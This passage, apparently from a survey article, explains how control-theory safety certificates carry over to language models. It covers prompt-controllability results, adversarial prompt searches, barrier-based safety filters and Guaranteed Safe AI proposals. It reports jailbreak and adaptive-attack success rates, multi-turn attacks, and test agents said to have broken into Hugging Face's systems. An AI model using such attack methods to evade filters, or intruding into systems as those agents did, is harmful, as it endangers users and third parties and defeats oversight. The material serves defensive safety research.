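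A certificate for the reduced model guarantees nothing about the full system unless the discarded effect is bounded. If somebody proves that |2000z| never exceeds 0.1, then |x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x(0)| + 0.1. This is the input-to-state bound from ordinary control theory, with the missing variables treated as a disturbance. Wei and colleagues note that, for any model, the guarantee is exactly as strong as the bound on the model's error.

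For stable linear systems, *balanced truncation* provides a suitable bound. It ranks combinations of variables by how strongly inputs can excite them and how strongly they affect the outputs, then discards the lowest-ranked ones. In the 1980s, Dale Enns and Keith Glover showed that the resulting error in the system's response, relative to the size of the input, is at most twice the sum of the discarded ranking values. If those values are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002, the error is at most 3.4% of the size of the input. But the theorem assumes that the full system is stable, so it cannot be used to prove stability, and no comparably general bound exists for nonlinear systems.

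### Learned reachability and sampling

*Reachability analysis* calculates the set of states from which a controller can avoid danger, even under the worst allowed disturbance. The standard method solves a partial differential equation on a grid and becomes impractical beyond about six variables. Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin's DeepReach (2020) instead trains a neural network to approximate the solution. Their tests included a nine-variable problem in which three vehicles avoid one another.

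The network's output may be wrong, so Albert Lin and Bansal added a correction in 2023. Their method simulates trajectories from sampled states and shrinks the proposed safe set until failures are rare enough. This limits the probability of failure for states drawn from a specified distribution, but individual states in the set may still be unsafe.

The number of samples needed for such a claim does not depend on dimension. The earlier limit of about 0.01% after 30,000 trials without a failure is the same whether the state has two variables or 4,096.

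In high dimension, almost every state can be close to a failure even when failures are rare. Suppose a state consists of 4,096 independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails whenever the first exceeds 4.5. Only about three random states in a million fail, so a test of 30,000 has a 90% chance of finding no failures. A typical state is about 64 units from the origin, but increasing its first number by about 4.5, or 7% of that distance, makes it fail. The low failure rate holds for random states, but it offers no protection against an adversary or a feedback loop that pushes the state in this direction.

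### The largest systems by 2026

The table lists some of the largest published examples. Specialised studies may contain larger ones.

| System | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heat model, Bak and colleagues | 1 billion variables | Numerical check at selected times before a deadline |
| Chain of cubic equations, *Sparse sum-of-squares (SOS) optimization* | 50 variables | Quadratic Lyapunov function found by optimisation |
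| Humanoid model with a linear controller, *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* | 30 variables | Region of attraction found by optimisation |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar and a neural controller, Yang and colleagues | 8 variables in the proof | Formal verification over a region |
| Vehicles avoiding one another, DeepReach | 9 variables | Learned approximation, tested by sampling |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions with a neural controller, Li and colleagues | 12 variables | More than a million successful simulations, but the Lyapunov condition fails at some states |
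| Robots with a shared neural barrier, Qin and colleagues | 1,024 agents | Simulation, with conditions enforced at samples |

The two optimisation results come close to formal proof. A valid solution proves that the conditions hold for the polynomial model, but the solvers use rounded arithmetic, so their solutions may not be exactly valid. Neither result involves a neural network. Among nonlinear systems with neural controllers, the formally verified example is much smaller than the largest one checked by sampling.

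Even small systems remain useful tests for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov problem for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, proposed by the team behind the α,β-CROWN verifier. To avoid sines and cosines, the team replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A proof about that network extends to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

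## Can a large language model be described as a control system?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes each step from the previous one by a known rule, apart from some deliberate randomness. That makes it a dynamical system in the same sense as the cart. Researchers can describe it in at least four ways, which differ in what they count as the state and as a time step. A proof based on one description does not automatically apply to the others.

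### How a language model produces text

A program splits the text into tokens, and the model turns each token into a vector of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an operation called *attention* adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then a small network processes the vector. The resulting vector is the token's hidden state at that layer.

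After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program makes each token's probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the *temperature*. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the first token's probability rises to 87%, and as T approaches 0 that probability approaches 100%. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

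### Four choices of state and time

| Formulation | State | Input | One step of time | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers as time | Hidden states of the tokens so far | A vector that somebody adds to a hidden state | One layer | Only rounding errors, once the prompt is fixed |
| Tokens as time | The text so far, or its most recent part | Tokens that a person or program inserts | One token | The random choice of the next token |
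| Dialogue turns as time | The conversation so far | The user's message, or the designer's hidden instructions | One exchange | The random choice of tokens and, for the designer, the user's message |
| Slow supervisor | The state of a physical machine | Commands from a fast controller, whose settings the language model chooses | Continuous for the machine, one call for the language model | Wrong, late or missing settings |

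With layers as time, the system is

h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l)) + u(l),

where h(l) contains the hidden states after l layers, F_l is the next layer's computation and u(l) is the added vector. Experiments that steer or filter hidden states use this form. The process stops after the last layer, so a theorem about what happens as time goes to infinity does not apply. Contraction can still hold over a fixed number of layers, but a designer may not want it. If each of 32 layers shrank differences by 10%, only about 3% of the difference between two prompts would remain at the end, and the model needs that difference to answer them differently.

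*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) measures time in tokens and defines the state as a fixed-length window of text. At each step, a new token enters the window and the oldest drops out. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the whole text, which grows with every token. At each step, either the controller inserts a token or the model generates one. In a motor-driven cart, by contrast, the motor's force and the cart's own motion act together. Because the whole text only grows, it can never return to an earlier state, and a harmful sentence stays in it permanently. With a fixed window, the sentence eventually drops out, although the reader has already seen it.

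For dialogues, Soatto and colleagues write

x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k), v(k)) + n(k),

where u is the user's message, v is the designer's own input, such as a hidden reminder to be nice, and n is the randomness in choosing tokens. An attacker tries to reach a toxic state in as few turns as possible, and the designer tries to delay this while interfering as little as possible. The formula they propose for the cost of interfering is zero whenever the conversation is harmless, so it would not discourage needless interventions as they intended. They do not expect anyone to solve this problem for real chatbots without strong simplifications, such as linear dynamics.

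### What can a prompt make a model produce?

Engineers call a system *controllable* if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other. This is desirable in an aircraft because the pilot provides the inputs. But a chatbot's inputs come from its users, so a proof that it is controllable would also show that an attacker can make it produce any output.

Almost every sequence of tokens is gibberish, so Soatto and colleagues consider only *meaningful* sentences, defined as those someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. They call a model controllable if, for each such sentence, some starting text makes the model produce it with probability close to one.

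They then prove two theorems about dialogues in which each turn is a single token. A user can set the last few tokens of the conversation at will only if each possible next token can be produced by some choice of the earlier text. The user is guaranteed this control if changing one particular token, with all the others fixed, produces every possible reply, each from a different choice. A chatbot would meet this second condition if it answered each letter with the next letter of the alphabet, and Z with A, but not if it ignored the user.

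Soatto and colleagues conclude that chatbots are controllable, but this depends on the assumption that a well-trained model is effectively invertible if sentences with the same meaning count as one. They call this assumption the most fragile part of their analysis, because testing it would take experiments on an infeasible scale. Nobody has shown that it holds for a real model.

Bhargava and colleagues call a model *k-ε controllable* on a set of examples if, for all but a fraction ε of them, some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model produce the desired output. To measure this, they took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to 10 tokens to put before each one that would make a chosen target the model's top-ranked next token. For three models with 7 to 40 billion weights, the search succeeded for more than 97% of passages when the target was the word that actually came next,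 and at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked highest.

When Bhargava and colleagues picked target tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the search succeeded 46% of the time on the one model for which they give a figure. Some of the lowest-ranked tokens became the top-ranked token after the search added four tokens or fewer. An attacker may therefore be able to make a model produce output that it almost never produces in ordinary use. Bhargava and colleagues describe the remaining random targets as unreachable, but a failed search does not prove this, so the percentages are lower bounds. They tested only single output tokens, on models from 2023.

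They also prove a limit on what a prompt can do to a single attention layer. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each token. Let y be the average at some position before anyone adds tokens, and let g be the total weight of the existing tokens. Each of k added tokens contributes a vector of length at most R, with weight at most w. To reach a target output, the added vectors must cancel y⊥, the part of y that is perpendicular to the target. This is impossible if

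g·|y⊥| > k·w·R.

With g = 20, |y⊥| = 1, R = 1 and w = 2.7, no prompt of fewer than 8 tokens can work. But w = e^α, where α grows with the layer's weights and the size of the token vectors. If α rises from 1 to 10, w rises to about 22,000, and the theorem does not rule out even a one-token prompt. The theorem also does not cover the stacked layers of a real model.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) cites a later survey by Nosrati and colleagues that adds stability, robustness and observability (whether a system's outputs reveal its state). It also cites demonstrations in which attackers got robots controlled by language models to perform unsafe physical actions.

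### A language model as a slow supervisor

Du and Chan's survey concerns language models that influence physical machines. A model that takes seconds to reply cannot stabilise a drone that needs a correction every few milliseconds. They therefore recommend a fast controller with a stability proof, and a language model that only adjusts the controller's settings θ, such as a target or a speed limit. The settings stay fixed until the model's next reply.

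This arrangement resembles a machine controlled over an unreliable network. A slow reply acts like a delay. A failed call acts like a lost message, or *dropout*, after which the controller keeps its last settings. Engineers have long had methods for both. A *hallucination*, which is a plausible but wrong reply, is harder to handle because the controller accepts it. Du and Chan treat it as an error δ added to the ideal settings, and assume that

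P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε)

for some function β. If changing the settings by one unit changes the controller's output by at most L, the error disturbs the machine's input by at most L|δ|. Input-to-state stability then limits the effect of any bounded error.

Suppose a language model chooses the cart's target r, and the controller is u = −(p − r) − 0.4v. If the correct target is 0, a wrong r acts like an extra force of r newtons. If the error never exceeds 0.1 metres, the cart eventually stays within about 0.32 metres of the correct target.

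Du and Chan offer this argument as a design template, not a theorem, and each application must supply its own assumptions. The assumption about β does not limit the worst error. Small chances add up over many calls, so unless β falls to zero at some point, one reply may eventually put the target beyond the wall. The errors may also depend on the state. If the model makes larger mistakes in unusual situations, its error can grow with the machine's deviation, as unmodelled dynamics do. A bound measured in normal operation is then no use.

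Finding a suitable β requires a reliable bound on a language model's error, which Du and Chan concede current methods cannot provide. They consider this the field's most important open theoretical problem. A model can be confident and wrong, so its own probabilities do not measure its error rate. One partial remedy is *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases to choose a set of answers that contains a correct one with, say, 95% probability. A robot can then ask for help whenever the set contains more than one answer. But the 95% is an average over cases like the past ones, and an attacker or a new environment may produce different cases. It also measures only how often the answers are wrong, not how far off they are. For an instruction such as "tidy the room", there may be no single ideal setting from which to measure an error.

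Designers can avoid this by limiting the settings. If the cart's controller accepts only targets between −0.1 and 0.1, the error cannot exceed 0.1 whatever the model writes. This guarantee depends on the limiter, which engineers can check without any knowledge of the language model. However, switching between settings that are each stable can still make a machine unstable, and Du and Chan found that researchers have mostly not analysed this for language models. The strongest guarantees in their survey come from systems that use the language model only at the design stage, for example to write industrial controller code that other software verifies before it is run.

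### How far does the comparison hold?

A proof about a language model can start from exact equations, whereas a proof about an aircraft relies on equations for airflow that always leave something out. The model's developers know every weight, so they can compute the next layer's hidden states exactly, apart from rounding. This removes one common reason why proofs fail in practice, but it does not make a proof computationally tractable in thousands of dimensions.

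The safe set is a much bigger problem. For the cart it is p ≤ 1, which anyone can check by measuring p, but there is no agreed definition of harm as a set of hidden states. The hidden states may not contain the necessary information. Suppose a homeowner and a burglar type the same question about how to disable an alarm. The model's hidden states are identical, so no set of hidden states can include one case and exclude the other.

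Soatto and colleagues argue that designers cannot define toxic states by a procedure and have to learn them from labelled examples. People disagree about such labels. In one dataset, people had judged which of two replies was less harmful. The classifier that Soatto and colleagues took as their gold standard matched those judgments 72% of the time, compared with 52% for always giving the same answer. With a barrier function built on such a classifier, designers could prove that the classifier's score stays within a limit, but not that the replies are harmless.

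Stability proofs also need a target state, but a conversation has no state to which it should return, since a chatbot that always returned to the same state would repeat itself. Forward invariance fits better than asymptotic stability because it requires only that the system stay out of an unsafe set. However, specifying that set requires a definition of harm, which nobody has.

A language model that can run programs or send messages is called an *agent*. Its hidden states and transcript only partly describe the environment it changes. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the relevant state included another company's computers. A proof about such an agent's behavior would need a model of everything the agent can affect.

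### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build such models. They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for powerful AI systems, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
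- A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

This generalises the proofs for machines, where the world model is the equations of motion and the specification is a safe set. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). They believe strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the state space it has not yet covered. A supermartingale certificate would reach level 9.

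The verifier doesn't have to analyse the neural network itself. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, accepts that such analysis is unlikely to be practical for models like today's chatbots. He suggests a *gatekeeper* that lets an AI system's output take effect only if the system also supplies a proof that the output meets the specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking it takes little computation. Like run-time assurance, the gatekeeper works however badly the system was trained.

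Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses proposals that would require predicting the biological effects of DNA, which he says is far beyond current science. Omohundro replies that a DNA synthesis machine could instead accept only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. That is a sensible safeguard, but the proof would show only that the machine follows the board's list. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

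Nora Ammann, another co-author, replies more generally in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model can be true without being exact, for example by stating only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the model covers everything that could really happen, a safety proof for it also holds in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way, checking the specification against every behaviour in some large set instead of predicting what each person will do.

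This works well for temperatures, but much less well for conversation. If the model includes almost every way people could react to a sentence, the verifier will reject almost every sentence because it might lead to harm. If the model includes fewer reactions, someone has to show that real people never react in other ways. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how to construct such a model of human psychology, and neither her post nor the original proposal gives a worked example.

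Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens as n grows, and it requires justifying the value of ε, which is as hard as bounding β for a language model.

They add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan. A system could also be very good at finding plans without containing a model that people could audit. They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

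Specifying harm is difficult here too. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but it would require a reliable way to determine what a model believes. A measurable substitute for harm may no longer correspond to real harm once a capable system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do.

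The proposal is most convincing where the specification is already precise. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using language models to translate programs between programming languages, with a proof that the new program behaves like the old one. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the proposal, describes a small network that had learned to add. An automated tool converted what the network had learned into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of general AI systems. He also expects that developers who built only verified tools would lose out to competitors.

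## What have barrier methods achieved on language models so far?

Nobody can write down harm as a set of hidden states, so researchers building safety filters for language models use a classifier instead. They train it to give a harm score to text, or to the hidden states behind the text, and define the barrier function h as some limit minus that score. The filter computes h at each step of generation and, when h gets too low, slightly changes the token probabilities or the hidden states.

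*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey by control theorists, classifies such filters as *test-time alignment*, which means regulating a network from outside while it runs. This takes much less compute than retraining because the network's weights stay the same.

### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, treat the text so far as the state x and the addition of a token as one step of time. For each candidate token t, their filter scores the text with t added, and removes the token unless

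h(x + t) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x), with α between 0 and 1.

The filter then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose h(x) = 0.5, and three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would change h to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.3, the next value must be at least 0.35, so the filter removes the first token and the other two get 60% and 40%. With α = 0.8, the minimum is 0.1 and all three pass. With α = 1, the filter is an ordinary blacklist, which removes a token only if it would take h below zero. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* that, once tokens are removed, this rescaling changes the model's probabilities as little as possible, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

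This filter can try each token and compute the resulting score exactly, so unlike a filter on a robot arm, it needs no model of how the system moves. If the text starts with h ≥ 0 and some permitted token always exists, the score will always stay within its limit. But a user's prompt may already be past the limit. The algorithm also searches until it finds K permitted tokens, and it has no rule for what to do if there are fewer.

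In their 2024 experiment, Miyaoka and Inoue used a barrier filter to keep the text generated by Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) positive in sentiment. They defined h as a small sentiment classifier's "positive" score minus the larger of its "negative" and "neutral" scores. They compared the filter at α = 0.3 and α = 0.8 with a blacklist and with no filter, and report that the barrier condition kept the text positive with fewer interventions. This shows that the filter can control a classifier's score, but it does not measure how often the output is harmful, since a neutral sentence about the weather would count as a violation.

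The filter runs the classifier at least once for every permitted token it collects. With K = 30, a reply of 200 tokens takes at least 6,000 runs, although many of them can run in parallel.

A classifier trained on whole texts may also misjudge an unfinished sentence. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter might stop at "clumsy". Their 2025 version therefore generates several candidate blocks of tokens and checks the score only at the end of each block. This makes the filter less cautious, but the score may drop below the limit in the middle of a block. Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka's *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions* uses the original filter to keep advice and teaching chatbots on topic.

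Another way to judge an unfinished sentence is to estimate how it will end. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) filters tokens by the probability that the finished reply will be safe. Suppose the same three tokens lead to safe replies 99%, 95% and 50% of the time, and 88% of replies are safe without a filter. Removing the third token raises this to 97.5%. The method guarantees that the filtered model is safer on average than the original, and limits how often the filter interferes with a reply that would have been safe anyway. These guarantees are weaker than a barrier guarantee, which covers every reply, but they are closer to what a developer can measure. The method needs a classifier that estimates these probabilities well.

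### Moving the hidden states

A filter that edits hidden states does not have to score each candidate token. In 2024, Emily Cheng, Marco Baroni and Carmen Amo Alonso proposed a method based on a linear classifier, which scores a hidden state z as w·z for some learned vector w. If the score exceeds a limit c, the smallest change that brings it back is

z′ = z − ((w·z − c)/|w|²)·w.

For w = (3, 4), z = (2, 1) and c = 5, the score is 10, and the formula moves z to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 5. In a language model, the formula takes a few thousand multiplications per layer, which is negligible next to the model's own computation. Cheng and her co-authors reported that the method steered text away from toxicity while maintaining quality. Their guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the hidden states, not the text.

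*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the flat boundary with curved ones. Its method, BarrierSteer, trains four small neural networks as barrier functions on the hidden states at layer 20. The training data combined 320 kinds of request from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with nine attack methods that try to get around a model's refusals. The researchers kept another 80 kinds for testing. A separate classifier labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and every token in the reply received that label. This gave about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model.

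When a barrier is negative at the new hidden state z_t, BarrierSteer looks for the step u closest to z_t − z_{t−1}, the change since the previous token, that satisfies

∇h(z_t)·u ≥ −αh(z_t),

and replaces z_t with z_{t−1} + u. In one dimension, let h = 1 − z and α = 0.1, and suppose the state moves from 0.9 to 1.2. Then h = −0.2, so u can be at most −0.02, and the filter puts the state at 0.88. In effect, it cancels the movement towards harm and leaves movement in other directions alone. But if the previous state was also 1.2, the filter moves the state only to 1.18, which is still outside the safe set. Tran and colleagues accept that a single update may not be enough.

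The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer. The adaptive attack, which was not part of the training data, searches for prompts that work while the filter is running.

| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
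| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points on every model. The closest competitor was SaP, a 2025 method with flat boundaries that runs an optimisation each time it corrects a hidden state. With SaP, the known attacks still succeeded 5% to 24% of the time and the adaptive attack 63% to 76%. Reminding the model in the prompt to behave responsibly stopped the adaptive attack on Llama-2-7B almost as well as BarrierSteer did, but the model then refused 68% of harmless prompts.

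BarrierSteer also runs quickly, adding 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrects, compared with 140 to 191 milliseconds for SaP. On one set of test prompts, Qwen2-1.5B took 35 seconds without a filter, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

The results against known attacks are impressive, but the tests combined new harmful requests with attack methods from the training data. Against the adaptive attack on Gemma, the filter may have done very little. The attack's 53% success rate is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 23 points. At every other steering strength Tran and colleagues tried, the attack succeeded 64% to 73% of the time.

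The choice of strength α matters on the other models too. The paper gives α = 0.01 for its main results, but its fuller tables show that the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama come from α = 0.1. No single value works well on every model. With α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeds against Ministral 61% of the time, and with α = 0.1, Qwen refuses 60% of harmless prompts.

Qwen's maths score halved with BarrierSteer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method preserves usefulness. The barrier may not be the cause, since the score was just as low at a tenth of the strength, and SaP and two simpler methods that edit hidden states lowered it by about the same amount. The way all four methods were run could be responsible, but the paper does not explain the drop.

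BarrierSteer can also combine barriers from separate training runs. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 kinds of harm on Qwen2-1.5B and merged them into

H = −(1/κ)·ln(Σ e^(−κh_k)),

a smooth function that is never larger than the smallest h_k. On 1,120 test prompts, the rate of harmful replies fell from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with an average of 4.7% for a single barrier.

That result depends on setting κ = 0.01. If all 14 barriers have the same value h, H is then h − 264, so when the filter acts, it pushes as if the state were far outside the safe set. With κ = 50, H stays within about 0.05 of the smallest barrier, which is what a designer would normally want, but 7.6% of replies were harmful at that setting. The low rate probably comes more from a very strong push than from an accurate combination of the barriers. Tran and colleagues do not report refusals or usefulness in this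 test, so the push may have damaged harmless replies as well.

### Looking further ahead

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. In 2025, Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Changliu Liu proposed a barrier function for whole dialogues that treats each exchange as one time step. They model how the conversation's state changes each turn and train a network to predict whether a new message would lead towards harm. The filter blocks such messages before the model answers them. In their tests on several models, the filter worked better against multi-turn attacks than safety training, prompts or small guard models. Its guarantee of safety at every turn depends on both the learned dialogue model and the classifier, so errors in either can undermine it, while CBF-LLM has only the classifier as a source of error.

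In the same year, Sathwik Karnik and Somil Bansal applied reachability analysis to the hidden states of language models. They learn a value that indicates whether a reply is heading for an unsafe region, so the filter can act before the text is harmful.

*RBCBF*, presented at ICML 2026, adds rollback. It treats a harmful reply as the result of risk that builds up over many tokens. It chooses when to intervene, then returns to an earlier point in the text and adjusts the token probabilities from there. Unlike a car, which cannot undo its approach to a wall, a language model can delete words that nobody has read yet. Rollback can therefore rescue a reply when no acceptable next token remains, but the model must generate part of the text again.

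### A theorem for an idealised model

The most rigorous results concern a simplified model of a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, by Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, treats depth in the network as continuous time and the tokens' vectors as the state. A toxicity classifier scores the last token, while the filter controls only the first. The main theorem is that, under mild assumptions, the classifier is a control barrier function for almost every choice of the network's weights.

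Even if control works for almost every weight at any given state, a particular model may still fail at some states. Suppose control fails exactly when a weight θ equals the state x. Only one value of θ fails at any given x, but every θ fails at some x. A developer therefore still has to check the condition at all the states their model may visit.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, address a different weakness. An ordinary barrier condition lets the state come as close to the limit as it likes, so a small error can carry it across. They use a *barrier Lyapunov function*,

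V = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which becomes infinite as h falls to a chosen margin ε. The filter requires

dV/dt ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c)),

where h_c is a target clearance above ε and β sets the speed of recovery. With ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, the values in their experiment, h must rise at a rate of at least 0.115 when it is at 0.2. At 0.3 it may stay level, and at 0.4 it may fall at up to 0.28. The first token affects h only through the motion of the last one, much as the cart's motor affects its position only through its velocity, so the filter has to enforce this condition one derivative further on.

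The theorem guarantees that h never falls below its starting value or h_c, whichever is smaller. It assumes that:

- the classifier's score is smooth, and the first token can influence it at every state in a certified region that the trajectory never leaves;
- h is already changing at an acceptable rate when the filter starts;
- the filter can apply an input of any size and updates it continuously.

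The equations leave out separate layers, rounding, the rule that a token can draw only on earlier tokens, and the random choice of the next token.

The test used two tokens moving on a circle. The score h is the cosine of the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction, minus 0.5, so the limit is at 60 degrees and the promised margin is at about 53 degrees. Over 150 undisturbed trials, the median closest approach to the limit was h = 0.340 (about 33 degrees) with the new filter and h = 0.080 (about 55 degrees) with the earlier one. The token never crossed the limit with either filter.

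However, two of the 150 trials with the new filter (1.3%) broke the guaranteed margin. The theorem does not cover these trials because the program that ran them updates the input at intervals. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause but have not tested it with shorter intervals. Under a disturbance of size 0.1 chosen to do the most damage, the token crossed the limit in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the old one. Doubling the disturbance raised these rates to 65% and 78%.

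To gain the extra clearance, the new filter typically used an input about 56 times as large as the earlier filter's. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of running the earlier filter with its limit moved inward by 0.1. In theory, this would protect the same margin, and it might need much smaller inputs.

Singh and colleagues write that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models". They leave applying the filter to future work, even for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

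### When the score is safe and the text is not

Suppose a model would give harmful replies to 10,000 out of a million requests, and the classifier gives a safe score to 2% of harmful replies. A perfect filter, which never lets the score cross its limit, stops 9,800 of them. The other 200 get through because they already satisfy the barrier condition, so a better controller or a stronger theorem about the score would not stop them.

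The 2% is also an average over some test set, but an attacker who learns which requests the classifier misses needs to send only one of them.

Filtering may also make the classifier less accurate. A filter that makes only the smallest change needed leaves the hidden state just inside the boundary, where a classifier is usually least reliable. The edited state may also differ from anything in the training data. An error rate measured on ordinary replies can therefore understate the error rate on filtered ones.

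A margin like the one Singh and colleagues propose helps with errors of known size. If the filter uses a smooth copy of a classifier, and the two scores never differ by more than 0.05, a margin of 0.1 on the copy keeps the original's score at least 0.05 inside its limit. But nobody has a similar bound on the difference between a classifier's score and actual harm.

Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee. A learned barrier cannot cover every possible reply, and even when the hidden state at layer 20 looks safe, the later layers (12 of them in Llama-2-7B) can still produce harmful text.

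### Telling good steering from a guarantee

BarrierSteer's experiments give a good reason to use barriers as a practical tool. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the same trained barriers to determine when to intervene but replaced the correction with one in a fixed direction. The known attacks then succeeded 12.5% or 18.2% of the time, depending on the kind of correction, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer. The barrier's gradient therefore seems to give a better direction for the correction, so the benefit comes from more than detecting when to intervene.

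The same paper contains evidence that the model's safety depends on how strongly the filter intervenes rather than on the theorem. The theorem holds for every positive α, yet on Qwen the adaptive attack succeeded 57% of the time with α = 0.001 and 13% with α = 0.1. A developer has to tune the filter's strength by experiment.

The filter has not yet been compared with a simpler version that stops and refuses whenever a barrier becomes negative, without steering. If the simpler version blocked as many attacks, steering would be worth using only if it led to more helpful replies.

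Harm in the test replies also needs to be measured independently of the training labels. BarrierSteer used the same classifier to label its training data and to score the test replies, so if the classifier misses a kind of harm, the barrier isn't trained to prevent it and the results don't count it. People, or at least a classifier with different training, could check a sample of the replies that the first classifier labelled harmless.

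Researchers could record h for every reply that the independent judge labels harmful. The classifier failed if h stayed positive throughout, and the controller failed if h went negative and the filter did not bring it back. Tran and colleagues do not separate these failures, so the 53% success rate against Gemma could come from either. A stronger controller would help only with controller failures.
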